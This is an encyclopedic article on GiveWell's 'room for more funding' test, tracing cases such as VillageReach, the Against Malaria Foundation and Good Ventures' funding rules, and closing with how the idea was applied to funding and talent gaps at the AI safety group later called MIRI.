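# Room for more funding: GiveWell's test of what an extra donation achieves, and its use in debates about AI safety

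## 2007–2014: GiveWell asks what the next donation will do

Room for more funding is the amount of extra money a charity can use before the good done per dollar falls below a chosen standard. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, made it one of its tests for recommending a charity. *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach*, from the career advice group and podcast producer 80,000 Hours, quotes GiveWell's goal of finding the charities that "save or improve lives the most per dollar". Most of the charities it picks protect very poor people from preventable disease. GiveWell developed alongside effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money or time can do the most good.

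In December 2009, Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* that donors need to know whether more money will lead to more of a charity's main programme. Without knowing this, he thought, they did not have enough reason to donate, even if the charity could show that the programme had changed lives, would probably continue to do so, and cost little for what it achieved. In its guide to the subject, GiveWell defines room for more funding in terms of what a marginal donation results in, meaning the next donation on top of the money the charity already has.

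### Averages and margins

A hypothetical charity shows how much the two can differ. It vaccinates 20,000 children, which takes all its nurses' time. With a little more money, it could pay overtime and send nurses to distant villages. Most of any money beyond that would go on posters and a conference.

| Money | Children vaccinated with it | Cost per child at this step | Average cost per child so far |
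|---|---|---|---|
| First $1,000,000 | 20,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Next $200,000 | 1,000 | $200 | $57 |
| Next $300,000 | 500 | $600 | $70 |

The last $200,000 bought vaccinations at $200 each, but a donor who reads the accounts after the charity has spent $1.2 million sees an average of $57, which looks excellent. How much room the charity had for more money depends on the standard that money has to meet, so a figure for that room is meaningless unless the standard is stated. If the donor knows another charity that vaccinates similar children for $100, there was no room for the last $200,000. If the best alternative costs $250, there was room for exactly $200,000. A donor willing to pay $600 per vaccination would find room for all $500,000.

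A relief effort can be necessary even if it has no room for more funding. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort in Japan had no such room because the Japanese government could pay for the best possible response itself. GiveWell added that it would never call the relief effort unnecessary.

### Scarce surgeons and movable money

GiveWell's standard example of a good programme that more money could not expand was Smile Train, which pays surgeons in developing countries to repair cleft lips and palates. The charity's charts implied that $250 paid for an operation. In *Smile Train* (2009), GiveWell divided the charity's expenses of about $85 million by the 90,000 to 95,000 operations it reported for 2008, and got a figure closer to $900.

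That comparison alone proves little about the next donation. The $900 figure is also an average, and some of the difference paid for training that surgeons need before they can operate. Better evidence came from Smile Train, which had told the post's author in 2006 that there was a "doctor shortage". The charity was paying for $250 operations wherever it could and had money left over. Less than half its spending directly funded surgery, and the rest went to things like educational materials, research and grants to other groups. Some of those groups flew American surgeons abroad, a model that Smile Train's charts presented as wasteful.

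A donor who knew the charity well replied under the post that its average cost was $250 and that more money meant more children treated. Another reader calculated that $86.7 million would pay for about 346,000 operations at $250 each, more than three times the number reported. Some of the confusion came from the $250 figure itself. According to a passage that a third reader copied from Smile Train's website, it was the charity's average contribution to a partner hospital, which also paid part of the cost. GiveWell later pointed to a newspaper article in which Smile Train's president conceded that some countries, such as Somalia and Haiti, had too few surgeons to meet the need. He did not admit a general shortage, but the same article reported that Smile Train was trying to give unrestricted money to Operation Smile, a rival it had accused of squandering millions. That would be hard to explain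 if Smile Train could still buy more operations at $250 each.

GiveWell argued in *"Room for more funding" continued* (2009) that a donor usually can't get round the problem by earmarking a gift for surgery. Say a charity puts $1 million of unrestricted money into surgery, and a donor gives $10,000 for surgery only. Because money is fungible, the charity can honour the restriction, move $10,000 of its unrestricted money to something else, and leave the surgery budget unchanged. The restriction forces a bigger budget only if the gift is larger than the unrestricted money already in the programme, and then only by the difference. Even then, the programme must be able to use the extra money.

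GiveWell went through the accounts of large international charities, found that most had a sizeable pool of unrestricted money, and guessed that donors' restrictions rarely changed what a charity spent its money on. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, thought this too strong. He expected that some charities, perhaps half, let earmarked gifts shift their spending even when they could undo the effect, though he admitted he had no first-hand knowledge. Another commenter answered that charities had no incentive to do so, since a programme only has to be big enough to advertise. Nobody in the exchange had data on what charities did. GiveWell advised donors to find an organisation whose existing priorities they accepted and give without restriction, which made sense whoever was right.

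### VillageReach and scenario analysis

Even with that advice, GiveWell needed to find out what an organisation's priorities were. *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"* describes GiveWell's early methods, which relied heavily on accounts. Growing expenses suggested that a charity was expanding. Very low reserves suggested that it might not last, and very high reserves suggested that it was accumulating money it could not spend. Donors can use checks like these to spot possible problems, but not to find out what the next half million dollars would pay for.

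In its first grant application, GiveWell asked charities what a significant increase in funding would allow them to do that they could not do otherwise. The answers were not very useful, because charities tried to tell GiveWell what it wanted to hear and often guessed wrong about what that was.

A better question came out of long conversations with VillageReach, which improves the supply of vaccines and other goods to rural clinics and which had run a pilot in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique, from 2002 to 2007. VillageReach had been GiveWell's top-rated charity since July 2009. When GiveWell first asked about its funding gap (the money it could use well minus what it had or expected from others), VillageReach replied with the minimum it needed to keep going, which is what funders normally want to know. GiveWell wanted the other end of the range, the most it could put to good use. By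 December, as it reported in GiveWell's *VillageReach's answer to the "room for more funding" question*, it had a schedule:

| Further unrestricted money | What would follow |
|---|---|
| None | VillageReach works in Cabo Delgado or in part of neighbouring Niassa, but not both |
| About $400,000 | It covers both for the coming year; it needs a further $1.2 million for the full three years |
| Over $1.5 million | It plans to enter more provinces, at about $1 million a year |
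| Over $2.5 million within a year | GiveWell probably suspends the recommendation |

In what GiveWell called scenario analysis, the charity states what it would do at each of several levels of total revenue. Because the levels refer to total revenue, it no longer matters which donor's dollar officially pays for what, so fungibility is no longer a problem. A year later, anyone can check whether the charity did what it said it would do at the level it reached.

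The check came out fairly well. VillageReach received about $2 million in unrestricted funding in 2010, a little over half of it through GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Your dollars at work*. This fell between the last two thresholds, and VillageReach planned, as expected, to expand into two more provinces, Gaza and Inhambane. It was behind schedule, partly because most of the money had not arrived until December. By October 2011, GiveWell (2011) was looking for a new first choice because VillageReach had met its needs for about the next year. The November list, GiveWell's *Top Charities* (2011), includes VillageReach among past favourites with limited room for more funding. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2011) asked when a charity or an evaluator had last told donors that successful fundraising had made other needs more urgent.

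The programme then ran into trouble. Local health workers depended on allowances from government budgets, which another funder supported, and they stopped delivering vaccines when that money did not arrive. GiveWell (2011) recorded in its running updates that distributions in Cabo Delgado took place in only 11 of 16 months. VillageReach decided to cover such gaps itself. By March 2012, GiveWell reported, VillageReach expected costs to be roughly twice the original figure and had cut its plan from eight provinces to four. It again had room for about $1.5 million, mainly because time had passed and some spending had moved. The scenario analysis had correctly predicted what VillageReach would attempt with more money, but did not account for the programme's dependence on government budgets.

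GiveWell was also having doubts about the pilot's past record. In *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012), it re-examined the evidence that the pilot had raised vaccination rates, because it had come to suspect that other causes, such as the provincial government's commitment, might explain the rise. GiveWell later wrote that its own process had "performed suboptimally". These doubts would have mattered just as much if no one had donated, whereas VillageReach lost first place in 2011 because the money had come in.

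GiveWell asked its other recommended charities the same question. The Nurse-Family Partnership, which sends nurses to visit first-time mothers in the United States, could run on existing commitments through 2015. The national foundation behind the KIPP charter schools had no pressing use for extra money either, but it referred GiveWell to its Houston network, which needed about $1.4 million to avoid cuts and could use another $12–13 million to open three schools. By 2012, GiveWell's *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* was calling room for more funding in some ways its "primary" criterion. GiveWell had little faith in its estimates of good done per dollar, and the programmes with the strongest evidence tended to have funders already. When a reader asked whether this was just cost-effectiveness under another name, GiveWell agreed that in concept it was, but said it now put most of its effort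 into finding gaps that other funders had left, and used rough estimates to choose among them.

### The Against Malaria Foundation

GiveWell replaced VillageReach at the top of its list with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a London charity that buys insecticide-treated bed nets and has partner organisations hand them out. GiveWell (2011) cited room for more funding among its reasons for the choice. Two years later, GiveWell had tracked $10.6 million in donations to AMF that resulted from its recommendation, and AMF had not spent most of the money.

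In November 2013, GiveWell published *Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status*, a long account of what had gone wrong. AMF's largest distribution before the money arrived had covered about 270,000 nets, in Malawi, with the charity Concern Universal as partner. It now had enough money for about 4 million. To spend it, AMF had to negotiate with national malaria programmes, which could also turn to the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative, each able to pay for most or all of a country's nets. AMF could often pay for only part, yet it asked for more in return, including a household survey beforehand, photographs and videos of the distribution, and follow-up visits every six months for three to four years. It also preferred to pay only for nets and leave shipping, distribution and monitoring to others. GiveWell also heard complaints that AMF was blunt and relied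 on email and telephone more than on meetings.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2012, updated 2013) lists Togo, Mali, Nigeria, Senegal and Sierra Leone as countries where AMF pursued distributions. The Sierra Leone deal fell through in September 2013. In two years of talks, AMF secured only one further distribution in Malawi, worth about $1 million. On 26 November GiveWell announced that it would not recommend more donations until AMF had committed most of the money it held.

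GiveWell's own figures still showed a sizeable global shortage of nets, but AMF lacked absorptive capacity, the ability to spend a given sum effectively in a given period with its existing staff, partners and plans.

AMF disagreed, and GiveWell published its reply. AMF said it could easily find people who wanted nets, and could have distributed every net it could buy if it had been willing to tolerate high rates of theft. It said it was waiting to protect its donors' money. Rob Mather, AMF's founder, added in the comments that some negotiations were well advanced and would use all the funds in hand. GiveWell accepted that it was better to spend money well after a delay than to spend it badly.

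Giving What We Can did not think a delay would do much harm. Its *Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation* (2013) reported AMF's argument that nets handed out somewhat later would do about as much good, and that AMF was highly confident of allocating everything within six months. AMF was asking for $5 million more, to pay for distributions it would have to decide on by the end of March. Giving What We Can kept AMF on its own list. It had also talked to Hassenfeld, and found GiveWell more positive about AMF in conversation than in print. GiveWell thought AMF more likely than not to disburse the money within six months and called a donation to it defensible, though it thought waiting was better. It had removed AMF partly because of its list's public influence and the incentives this gave charities. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2013) took the option of waiting seriously.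 GiveWell had rated AMF well above the remaining charities, so a donor could put money into a fund now and release it if AMF again had room for more funding.

By March 2014 AMF and GiveWell had reached a deadlock that neither had intended. AMF held about $14.5 million and expected to be some $5 million short if all its current negotiations succeeded, so it was not looking for further distributions. GiveWell would not send it more donors until the existing money was gone. The blog post *How To Move More Nets?* (2014) suggested that donors promise in advance to cover the shortfall, but left open whether anyone could hold them to it. A charity that plans a year ahead needs to know how much money it will have, so its room for more funding today depends partly on what it expects donors to do later.

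GiveWell added in brackets that donations on the scale it expected to direct would make AMF's problem worse, because AMF would have to find more distributions while each country still saw it as a minor funder. A very large sum, around $30–40 million, might make the problem easier, since AMF could then pay for an entire country's nets and negotiate from a stronger position. This is a more serious challenge to the usual picture, in which each step buys less than the one before and one number can describe the room, as with the invented vaccination charity above. If GiveWell was right about AMF, the next $5 million would have done little and the next $35 million might have done a good deal per dollar. No ordinary donor can act on that alone, because the gift has that effect only if others give the rest.

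The most important lesson GiveWell drew was about scale. It had known that its recommendation would multiply AMF's funds, but had not at first seen that AMF would then have to make a different kind of deal with a different kind of partner. In future it would spell out that risk. It had also let AMF assume that donors wanted every dollar to buy nets, when most of GiveWell's donors would have been happy to pay for shipping. It decided to interview more people who had worked with a charity, since the directness it liked in AMF may have put governments off. It also reminded donors that there were no "sure bets" in charity. GiveWell did not regret the recommendation. When a reader asked whether it would say the same with hindsight, it replied that the answer differed "at different margins". It thought bringing AMF up to a new scale had been worth the risk, but found it hard to say how much of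 the money had been needed to do that.

In 2014, AMF agreed to supply 676,000 nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo at a cost of about $2 million, its largest distribution so far. GiveWell welcomed the agreement in *Against Malaria Foundation finalizes distribution agreement for ~676,000 nets*, but did not yet make AMF a top charity again because most of the money remained uncommitted. After more agreements followed, GiveWell restored AMF's top-charity status in its November review, *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (2014).

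No single agreement in that review exceeds 730,000 nets, so AMF had reached agreements without the $30–40 million. It did so by easing its terms. It now paid some or all of the costs beyond the nets in several distributions, and it did not require its main Congolese partner to collect data on malaria cases, which both sides thought unreliable. The remark about large sums could still be right, because AMF told GiveWell that extra money mostly let it consider bigger distributions rather than more of them. Above $20 million, it said, it would look mainly at distributions of about 5 million nets, with more leverage over partners. It also said that several earlier conversations had stalled because it could not offer enough, but GiveWell had no details of those conversations and could not say whether other obstacles had contributed.

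This time GiveWell limited AMF's growth. AMF was considering possible distributions worth $36 million and could conceivably absorb $25 million, but GiveWell set a target of $10 million, as it explained in *Our updated top charities*. AMF had committed about $8.4 million during 2014 and had $6.8 million left to allocate. Another $10 million would give it twice what it had managed to commit that year, and $25 million would give it nearly four times as much. Half of the $10 million was already coming from one foundation, Good Ventures.

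## 2014–2026: Ranking funding gaps and sharing them with a large donor

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Facebook's founders. Its adviser, the Open Philanthropy Project, began as a team inside GiveWell, later became independent, and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. At the end of 2014, Good Ventures was about to give GiveWell's top charities slightly more than GiveWell expected all individual donors to give that year. Individual donors could therefore no longer tell what a gift would do from a charity's room for more funding. If Good Ventures was going to fill whatever room remained, a gift to AMF would reduce the amount Good Ventures gave and leave AMF with the same total.

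### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she has an incentive to give nothing and support something else. Bob has the same incentive, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell thought they should be honest with each other and pay half each. Michelle Hutchinson replied in the comments that if the two had similar values, it would not matter who paid, and they should fill the gap and choose the next best use for the remaining money together. On that view, the dilemma arises only because donors trust their own judgment about the next best use more than each other's.

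In one case, a donor told GiveWell they would give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which supports treatment for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell fully accounted for the donor's gift, it would direct $1 million less to SCI, which would end up with $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two outcomes, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed.

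GiveWell also had Good Ventures announce its grants before the giving season, so that Good Ventures could not wait to see what individuals gave. In a follow-up post, GiveWell said it was much less hesitant to offset a gift when a charity already had as much money as it could use productively than when a donor liked the charity more than GiveWell did.

### From charities to gaps

In 2014, GiveWell estimated the combined funding gap of its top charities at about $18 million, excluding GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households. In 2015, it estimated that they could use more than $100 million. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) ranks separate funding gaps as well as charities, because a charity's first million dollars can do far more good than its twentieth.

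Some gaps were for capacity-relevant funding, GiveWell's term for money that helps a charity grow or learn as well as paying for its programme. AMF needed $6.5 million to work in a fifth country with a fifth partner, which would show whether it could operate in more places. GiveWell also wanted every top charity to receive at least $1 million because of its recommendation, to give other charities a reason to try to meet its criteria.

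The rest was execution funding, which pays for more of the same programme. GiveWell divided it into three levels according to how likely the charity was to need it. A charity that filled Level 1 had about a 50% chance of not being held back by a lack of money that year. Filling Level 2 raised that chance to about 80%, and filling Level 3, which the charity would probably not need, raised it to about 95%.

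For AMF, GiveWell started from five deals in four countries, worth $70.4 million in total. AMF could keep negotiating them only if it held the money. It had $18.5 million and expected $1.6 million more from donors GiveWell had not influenced. Subtracting that $20.1 million left a gap of $50.3 million, made up of the $6.5 million for a fifth country and $43.8 million at Level 1. This was a change from 2013, when GiveWell had stopped recommending AMF until it committed the money it held. GiveWell now accepted that AMF needed money in hand to reach a deal at all. AMF had reached no new agreements in 2015, and GiveWell called the funding "a good bet, but a risky one".

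These were the nine highest-ranked gaps, with what GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures pay:

| Priority | Charity | Kind of gap | Size ($m) | From Good Ventures ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deworm the World | Capacity-relevant | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 | AMF | Capacity-relevant | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | GiveDirectly | Incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | SCI | Incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | GiveDirectly | Capacity-relevant | 8.8 | 8.8 |
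| 2 | Deworm the World | Execution Level 2, possibly capacity-relevant | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | AMF | Execution Level 1 | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| 3 | SCI | Execution Level 1 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 3 | AMF | Execution Level 2 | 24.0 | 0 |

GiveWell estimated that bed nets did about ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. It still ranked the first $1 million for GiveDirectly above a $43.8 million gap at the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bed nets. This order was possible because GiveWell ranked individual funding gaps rather than whole charities.

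### Funging, matching and splitting

Good Ventures could have filled most of these gaps alone. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) explains why it did not and compares three ways of sharing them.

Under funging, Good Ventures would wait for individuals to give and then fill whatever gaps remained. This would close every gap at the lowest cost to Good Ventures, but an individual's $100 would only save Good Ventures $100, so individuals who understood this would have no reason to give. Under matching, Good Ventures would add a dollar for every dollar from individuals, so the same $100 would bring the charity $200. Individuals would have more reason to give, but their choices would also determine how much Good Ventures spent and where, which might be far from the best use of its money. Under splitting, Good Ventures would commit to a fixed share of a gap regardless of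 what others gave. An individual's $100 would then add $100 to the charity's funding, though some gaps worth filling might stay open.

GiveWell chose splitting, with an exception for the most valuable gaps, which it called "must-fund". These were the capacity-relevant and incentive gaps, and their total, X, was $24.9 million. Y was the total of all the gaps good enough to offer individual donors with a clear conscience. GiveWell counted the first eight gaps in the ranking, which came to $76.8 million, and half of the ninth, AMF's $24 million gap, so Y was $88.8 million. Good Ventures would give all of X or half of Y, whichever was greater, so GiveWell recommended half of Y, or $44.4 million. The cut-off was a judgment, and counting the whole of the ninth gap would have raised the recommendation by $6 million.

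Good Ventures then funded the gaps in order until its money ran out partway through AMF's Level 1 gap, leaving $27.5 million of that gap unfilled. GiveWell expected other donors to give about $15 million by the end of January, which was not enough to close it. GiveWell therefore ranked AMF first for individual donors, because their next dollar would do the most good there. It rated Deworm the World just as highly as an organisation, but Good Ventures had already funded everything the charity was likely to need.

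The rule worked for a single year, but Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell on the Open Philanthropy Project, noticed a problem with repeating it every year. Suppose any unfilled gap carries over in full to the next year, and Good Ventures always fills half of the gap it finds. If a donor gives $100 now, next year's gap is $100 smaller. Good Ventures then gives $50 less that year, $25 less the next and $12.50 less the year after, which leaves the charity only $12.50 better off. If some needs lapse before anyone meets them, the gift achieves more, because part of it pays for something that would otherwise never have happened. Shulman calculated that the $100 would eventually be worth about $18 if a tenth of the unfilled gap lapsed each year, and about $67 if half did.

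GiveWell had noticed a version of this in 2014 but called the link "very indirect and rough", because circumstances changed so much from year to year. A reader of Shulman's analysis added that early money might help a young charity grow, which would widen its later funding gap. Both points make the offset smaller and harder to predict, but they don't show that splitting gives an individual the full $100 of extra impact over several years. Shulman suggested that Good Ventures could pay half of only the new gap each year.

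### The last dollar

GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the rule after one year. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) asked what Good Ventures would eventually do with money it held back. In 2015, the Open Philanthropy Project had assumed that its "last dollar" would do about as much good as a cash transfer. Most of GiveWell's top charities easily beat that.

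Karnofsky now thought the last dollar might do much better. Billions of dollars' worth of better opportunities might turn up in work for the far future, in helping animals, in reducing risks from AI or pandemics, or in something nobody had thought of. To illustrate, he gave each of these four possibilities an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar do five times as much good as a dollar given to the top charities. The chance that at least one came true would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Since 34% of five is 1.7, a saved dollar would on average do about 1.7 times as much good as a dollar given to the top charities, even if it achieved nothing in the other cases.

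The 10% figures were only illustrative, and the result depends on them. At 5% each, the same calculation gives about 0.93, and the top charities could win. Karnofsky called his view a "very tentative, unstable guess" and said he had spent too little of 2016 on the question. Following that view alone would have meant giving the top charities as little as possible. He recommended $50 million anyway, about as much as the year before, because cutting the money sharply whenever his views changed would make it hard for charities and other donors to plan. He was also uncomfortable with giving only a trivial amount to proven ways of helping very poor people to save for more speculative projects.

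In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, the blogger Ben Hoffman found it strange that a foundation with about ten billion dollars to give would leave the best charities short. He could not see why Good Ventures funded AMF at all if its last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to AMF. Otherwise, he thought Good Ventures should fill the gaps, and because it had so much more money than other donors, its fair share seemed to be 80% or more rather than 50%. He also thought partial funding misled people. Donors who saw Good Ventures pay for part of AMF's gap would conclude that AMF was among the best uses of Good Ventures' money and that there was not enough money to go round, but Hoffman thought it very unlikely that both were true.

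Karnofsky replied under Hoffman's post that 50% was meant to approximate what Good Ventures and individual donors would have agreed to if they could have discussed it. He thought individual giving would probably grow, but would grow less if Good Ventures always paid for everything. In 2015 he had believed that the top charities were a better use of money than the last dollar Good Ventures would give, but not by much. He guessed that filling the gaps would have made Good Ventures' money do slightly more good, but that more would have been lost as individuals moved their own money to worse uses. He also worried that full funding would be hard to reverse. On whether donors were misled, he said that Good Ventures had been open about why it held back, and that telling donors their gifts would deliver nets that would not otherwise arrive was close to the truth.

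GiveWell's staff answered separately that GiveWell had no position on Good Ventures' last dollar. GiveWell recommended its top charities as the best options it knew of for donors with little time to choose. It agreed that it should correct misunderstandings more actively.

Karnofsky's case for 50% depended on a guess about how individuals would react. By the end of 2016 that guess no longer mattered for the top charities, because he did not want to give them more however individuals reacted. Hoffman was right that AMF's remaining gap did not mean Good Ventures was short of money, but an individual's gift could still buy nets that Good Ventures had decided not to buy.

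### What other funders would have done

Governments and the large malaria funders posed the same problem. GiveWell noted in *Revisiting leverage* (2018) that other funders had funded some of the net distributions that AMF considered but did not fund. GiveWell had begun to lower its estimates to allow for this.

By 2024, GiveWell was estimating, country by country, the chance that other funders would pay if it did not. For seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives children preventive medicine in the months when malaria spreads most, it put the chance that the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative would otherwise pay at 20% in one country and 65% in Togo. It then asked what those funders would do with the money they saved. If their alternative did half as much good per dollar, a dollar from GiveWell would be worth 35 cents plus half of 65 cents, or about 68 cents, in Togo,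 and 90 cents in the other country. A donation to a programme with a large funding gap can therefore achieve fairly little, because someone else would probably have filled the gap.

The adjustment can be large. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026) described a $276 million grant for AMF to supply 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. AMF's record-breaking 2014 agreement there was for 676,000 nets. Coefficient Giving (2026) paid $212 million of the grant. GiveWell thought that other funders would have provided half of the nets without the grant, so it costs $3 per net but $6 per additional net. GiveWell still expected the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths.

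### A bar that moves with the money

GiveWell was "cash-constrained" until 2021, its head of growth told Axios (*Philanthropy in the age of crypto*, 2021). Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, announced that Open Philanthropy was tripling its support to $300 million for the year, with tentative plans for $500 million in each of the next two. GiveWell had been looking for programmes at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It lowered this bar to between five and eight times, but still expected to have about $110 million left over, which it planned to hold for later. It reasoned that a dollar might do five times as much good in a year or two as it would if GiveDirectly handed it out now. Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (2021) reported a backlash from groups that thought this sent donors the wrong message.

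GiveWell ended up holding over only about $20 million. In *Update on GiveWell's strategy*, Arjmand (2022) told GiveWell's board that GiveWell had set out to find $60 million of additional room for more funding in 2021 and had found around $300 million. The amount of room depended partly on how hard GiveWell looked for it. Once researchers knew how much they had to find, they made larger first grants than they would have before, such as $28 million to the charity Malaria Consortium for nets.

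GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) set a target that GiveWell missed by more than half, making $418 million in grants in 2025. Weak fundraising was a large part of the reason. Open Philanthropy committed $350 million in 2022 instead of $500 million, and in 2023 Berger and Oehlsen announced $300 million to cover the next three years.

Coefficient Giving's funding recovered in 2026. It had promised $175 million for the year, and in July it raised this to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a "one-off surge" and says it expects much more giving from Good Ventures and others in the coming years. Other observers say some of that money will come from the founders and staff of the AI company Anthropic. Coefficient Giving wanted to fund good programmes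 before they became harder to find, and to give charities time to grow. It also warned that the future money might never arrive. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) expected total grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion.

GiveWell now sets its bar at a level where it expects to be able to fund every programme it finds that clears the bar. Earlier in 2026 it lowered the bar from eight to six times its benchmark, which it originally based on cash transfers. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the lower bar allows about $90 million in grants that it might not otherwise have made. It has also grown from 38 researchers to 85 in two years, so it can find more programmes that clear any given bar.

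Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health. It tries to keep this bar level with GiveWell's, since otherwise it could do more good by moving money to whichever organisation had the higher bar. Each dollar it gives must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It thinks this is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, so GiveWell's weakest grants, at six, still look better than Coefficient Giving's weakest.

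That conversion is uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's, compared with 1.27 times in a similar exercise in 2022. Coefficient Giving adjusted its conversion to allow for this. It had also raised, from 50% to 77%, its estimate of the share of the good done by GiveWell's grants that comes from better health, which it values more highly than GiveWell does. Together, the two changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better than before, so a large part of GiveWell's apparent advantage came from the new conversion.

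If the bar were fixed, a charity would run out of room when its next project fell below it. GiveWell's bar moves, so an increase in expected donations is enough to create room, even if no charity has changed its plans. GiveWell will always lower the bar far enough to use the money it expects, at least until it decides the bar is too low. In *How We're Scaling Our Impact* (2026), GiveWell promises to send donors elsewhere if it can no longer use their money cost-effectively, but it doesn't give a numerical threshold.

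Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argues that it makes little sense to call a charity "full" and that donors should think of room for more funding as having a price. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have paid for AMF's Congolese nets at about 16 times the benchmark for cost-effectiveness. If AMF's next project were at 12 times the benchmark, it would still be twice as cost-effective as GiveWell's bar requires. Lewars discloses that he advises major donors and runs a fund, so he has an interest in where they give.

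The value of an extra donation may be lower still. If GiveWell is going to fund everything above six times the benchmark, a gift to a project at 16 times mostly frees GiveWell's money for something near six. This is funging again, with GiveWell's pooled funds in the role that Good Ventures declined in 2015. Giving is still worthwhile, since six times the benchmark is a lot of good, but the best grants in the portfolio are a poor guide to what the next dollar does.

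GiveWell may also struggle to spend this much well. When Coefficient Giving promised the original $175 million, it already expected operational limits to stop GiveWell from spending all of it in 2026. GiveWell is now paying some smaller charities to build the capacity to use larger grants later. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects a big question in the coming years to be whether there are enough concrete plans to fund and enough leaders ready to carry them out.

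## 2011–2022: Money or people as the limit on AI safety

In February 2011, GiveWell asked the Singularity Institute what it would do with more money. The institute was a small research group in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It worked on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it wanted the first AI far more intelligent than people to be "friendly" to them. Karnofsky had written on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

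Karnofsky (2011) asked the institute's staff whether they had a funding gap and whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity, much the same questions GiveWell had asked VillageReach. He later called this a discussion of room for more funding. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff had no immediate plans for more money. They were thinking about better living and working space, and one colleague wanted to start a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects like diet. A project to build friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but they would first need to lay the groundwork and find the right team.

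Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the institute, agreed in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) that it seemed to have enough money for its current work. He thought the obvious use for more would be to expand the search for answers. The institute later said that the February interview had represented it badly, and it published a strategic plan and a list of projects that donors could support.

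In May 2012, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell still did not recommend the institute, and a lack of plans was no longer the main reason. He thought its arguments were weak and its approach might make AI more dangerous. He also doubted that it was well run, partly because it had lost $118,803 to theft in a year when its budget was $541,080. He thought the case for the institute having some funding was stronger than the case for its current level of funding, and that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause could put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

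In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, said that its recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Another commenter replied that many of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that he had not been able to run the organisation himself, and that spare money had kept it going until it found Luke Muehlhauser, who could. A charity can hardly say that it would use another $100,000 to survive until it finds a better director, though the money may end up paying for that.

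### Todd's case for talent gaps

GiveWell had run into a similar problem with its own growth. Its 2013 post *We can't (simply) buy capacity* explained that it had the money to hire more people and was trying to. Senior staff had to train and assess every new researcher, so hiring often lowered capacity at first. Six to twelve months or more could pass between starting a search and a new employee's first day. GiveWell said this experience had helped it see how complex it was to assess room for more funding for certain kinds of organisation.

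Benjamin Todd made a similar point about whole causes in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Borrowing GiveWell's term, he wrote that cash transfers had "huge room for more funding" and that anyone who thought nothing could beat them should worry mainly about money. He called other causes talent-constrained if adding a paid worker with a certain skill would create much more progress than adding money equal to that worker's salary.

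Todd thought effective altruists had found so many funding gaps because they had looked for them. The movement had begun by asking how to spend money well, and GiveWell chose charities that could use more donations. Another writer had argued that 50–80% of effective altruists should earn to give (take a well-paid job and donate much of the income), because AMF needed only a couple of staff and could absorb millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked AMF because it was short of money rather than people, and that someone who started from the example of GiveWell itself, or of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would reach the opposite conclusion.

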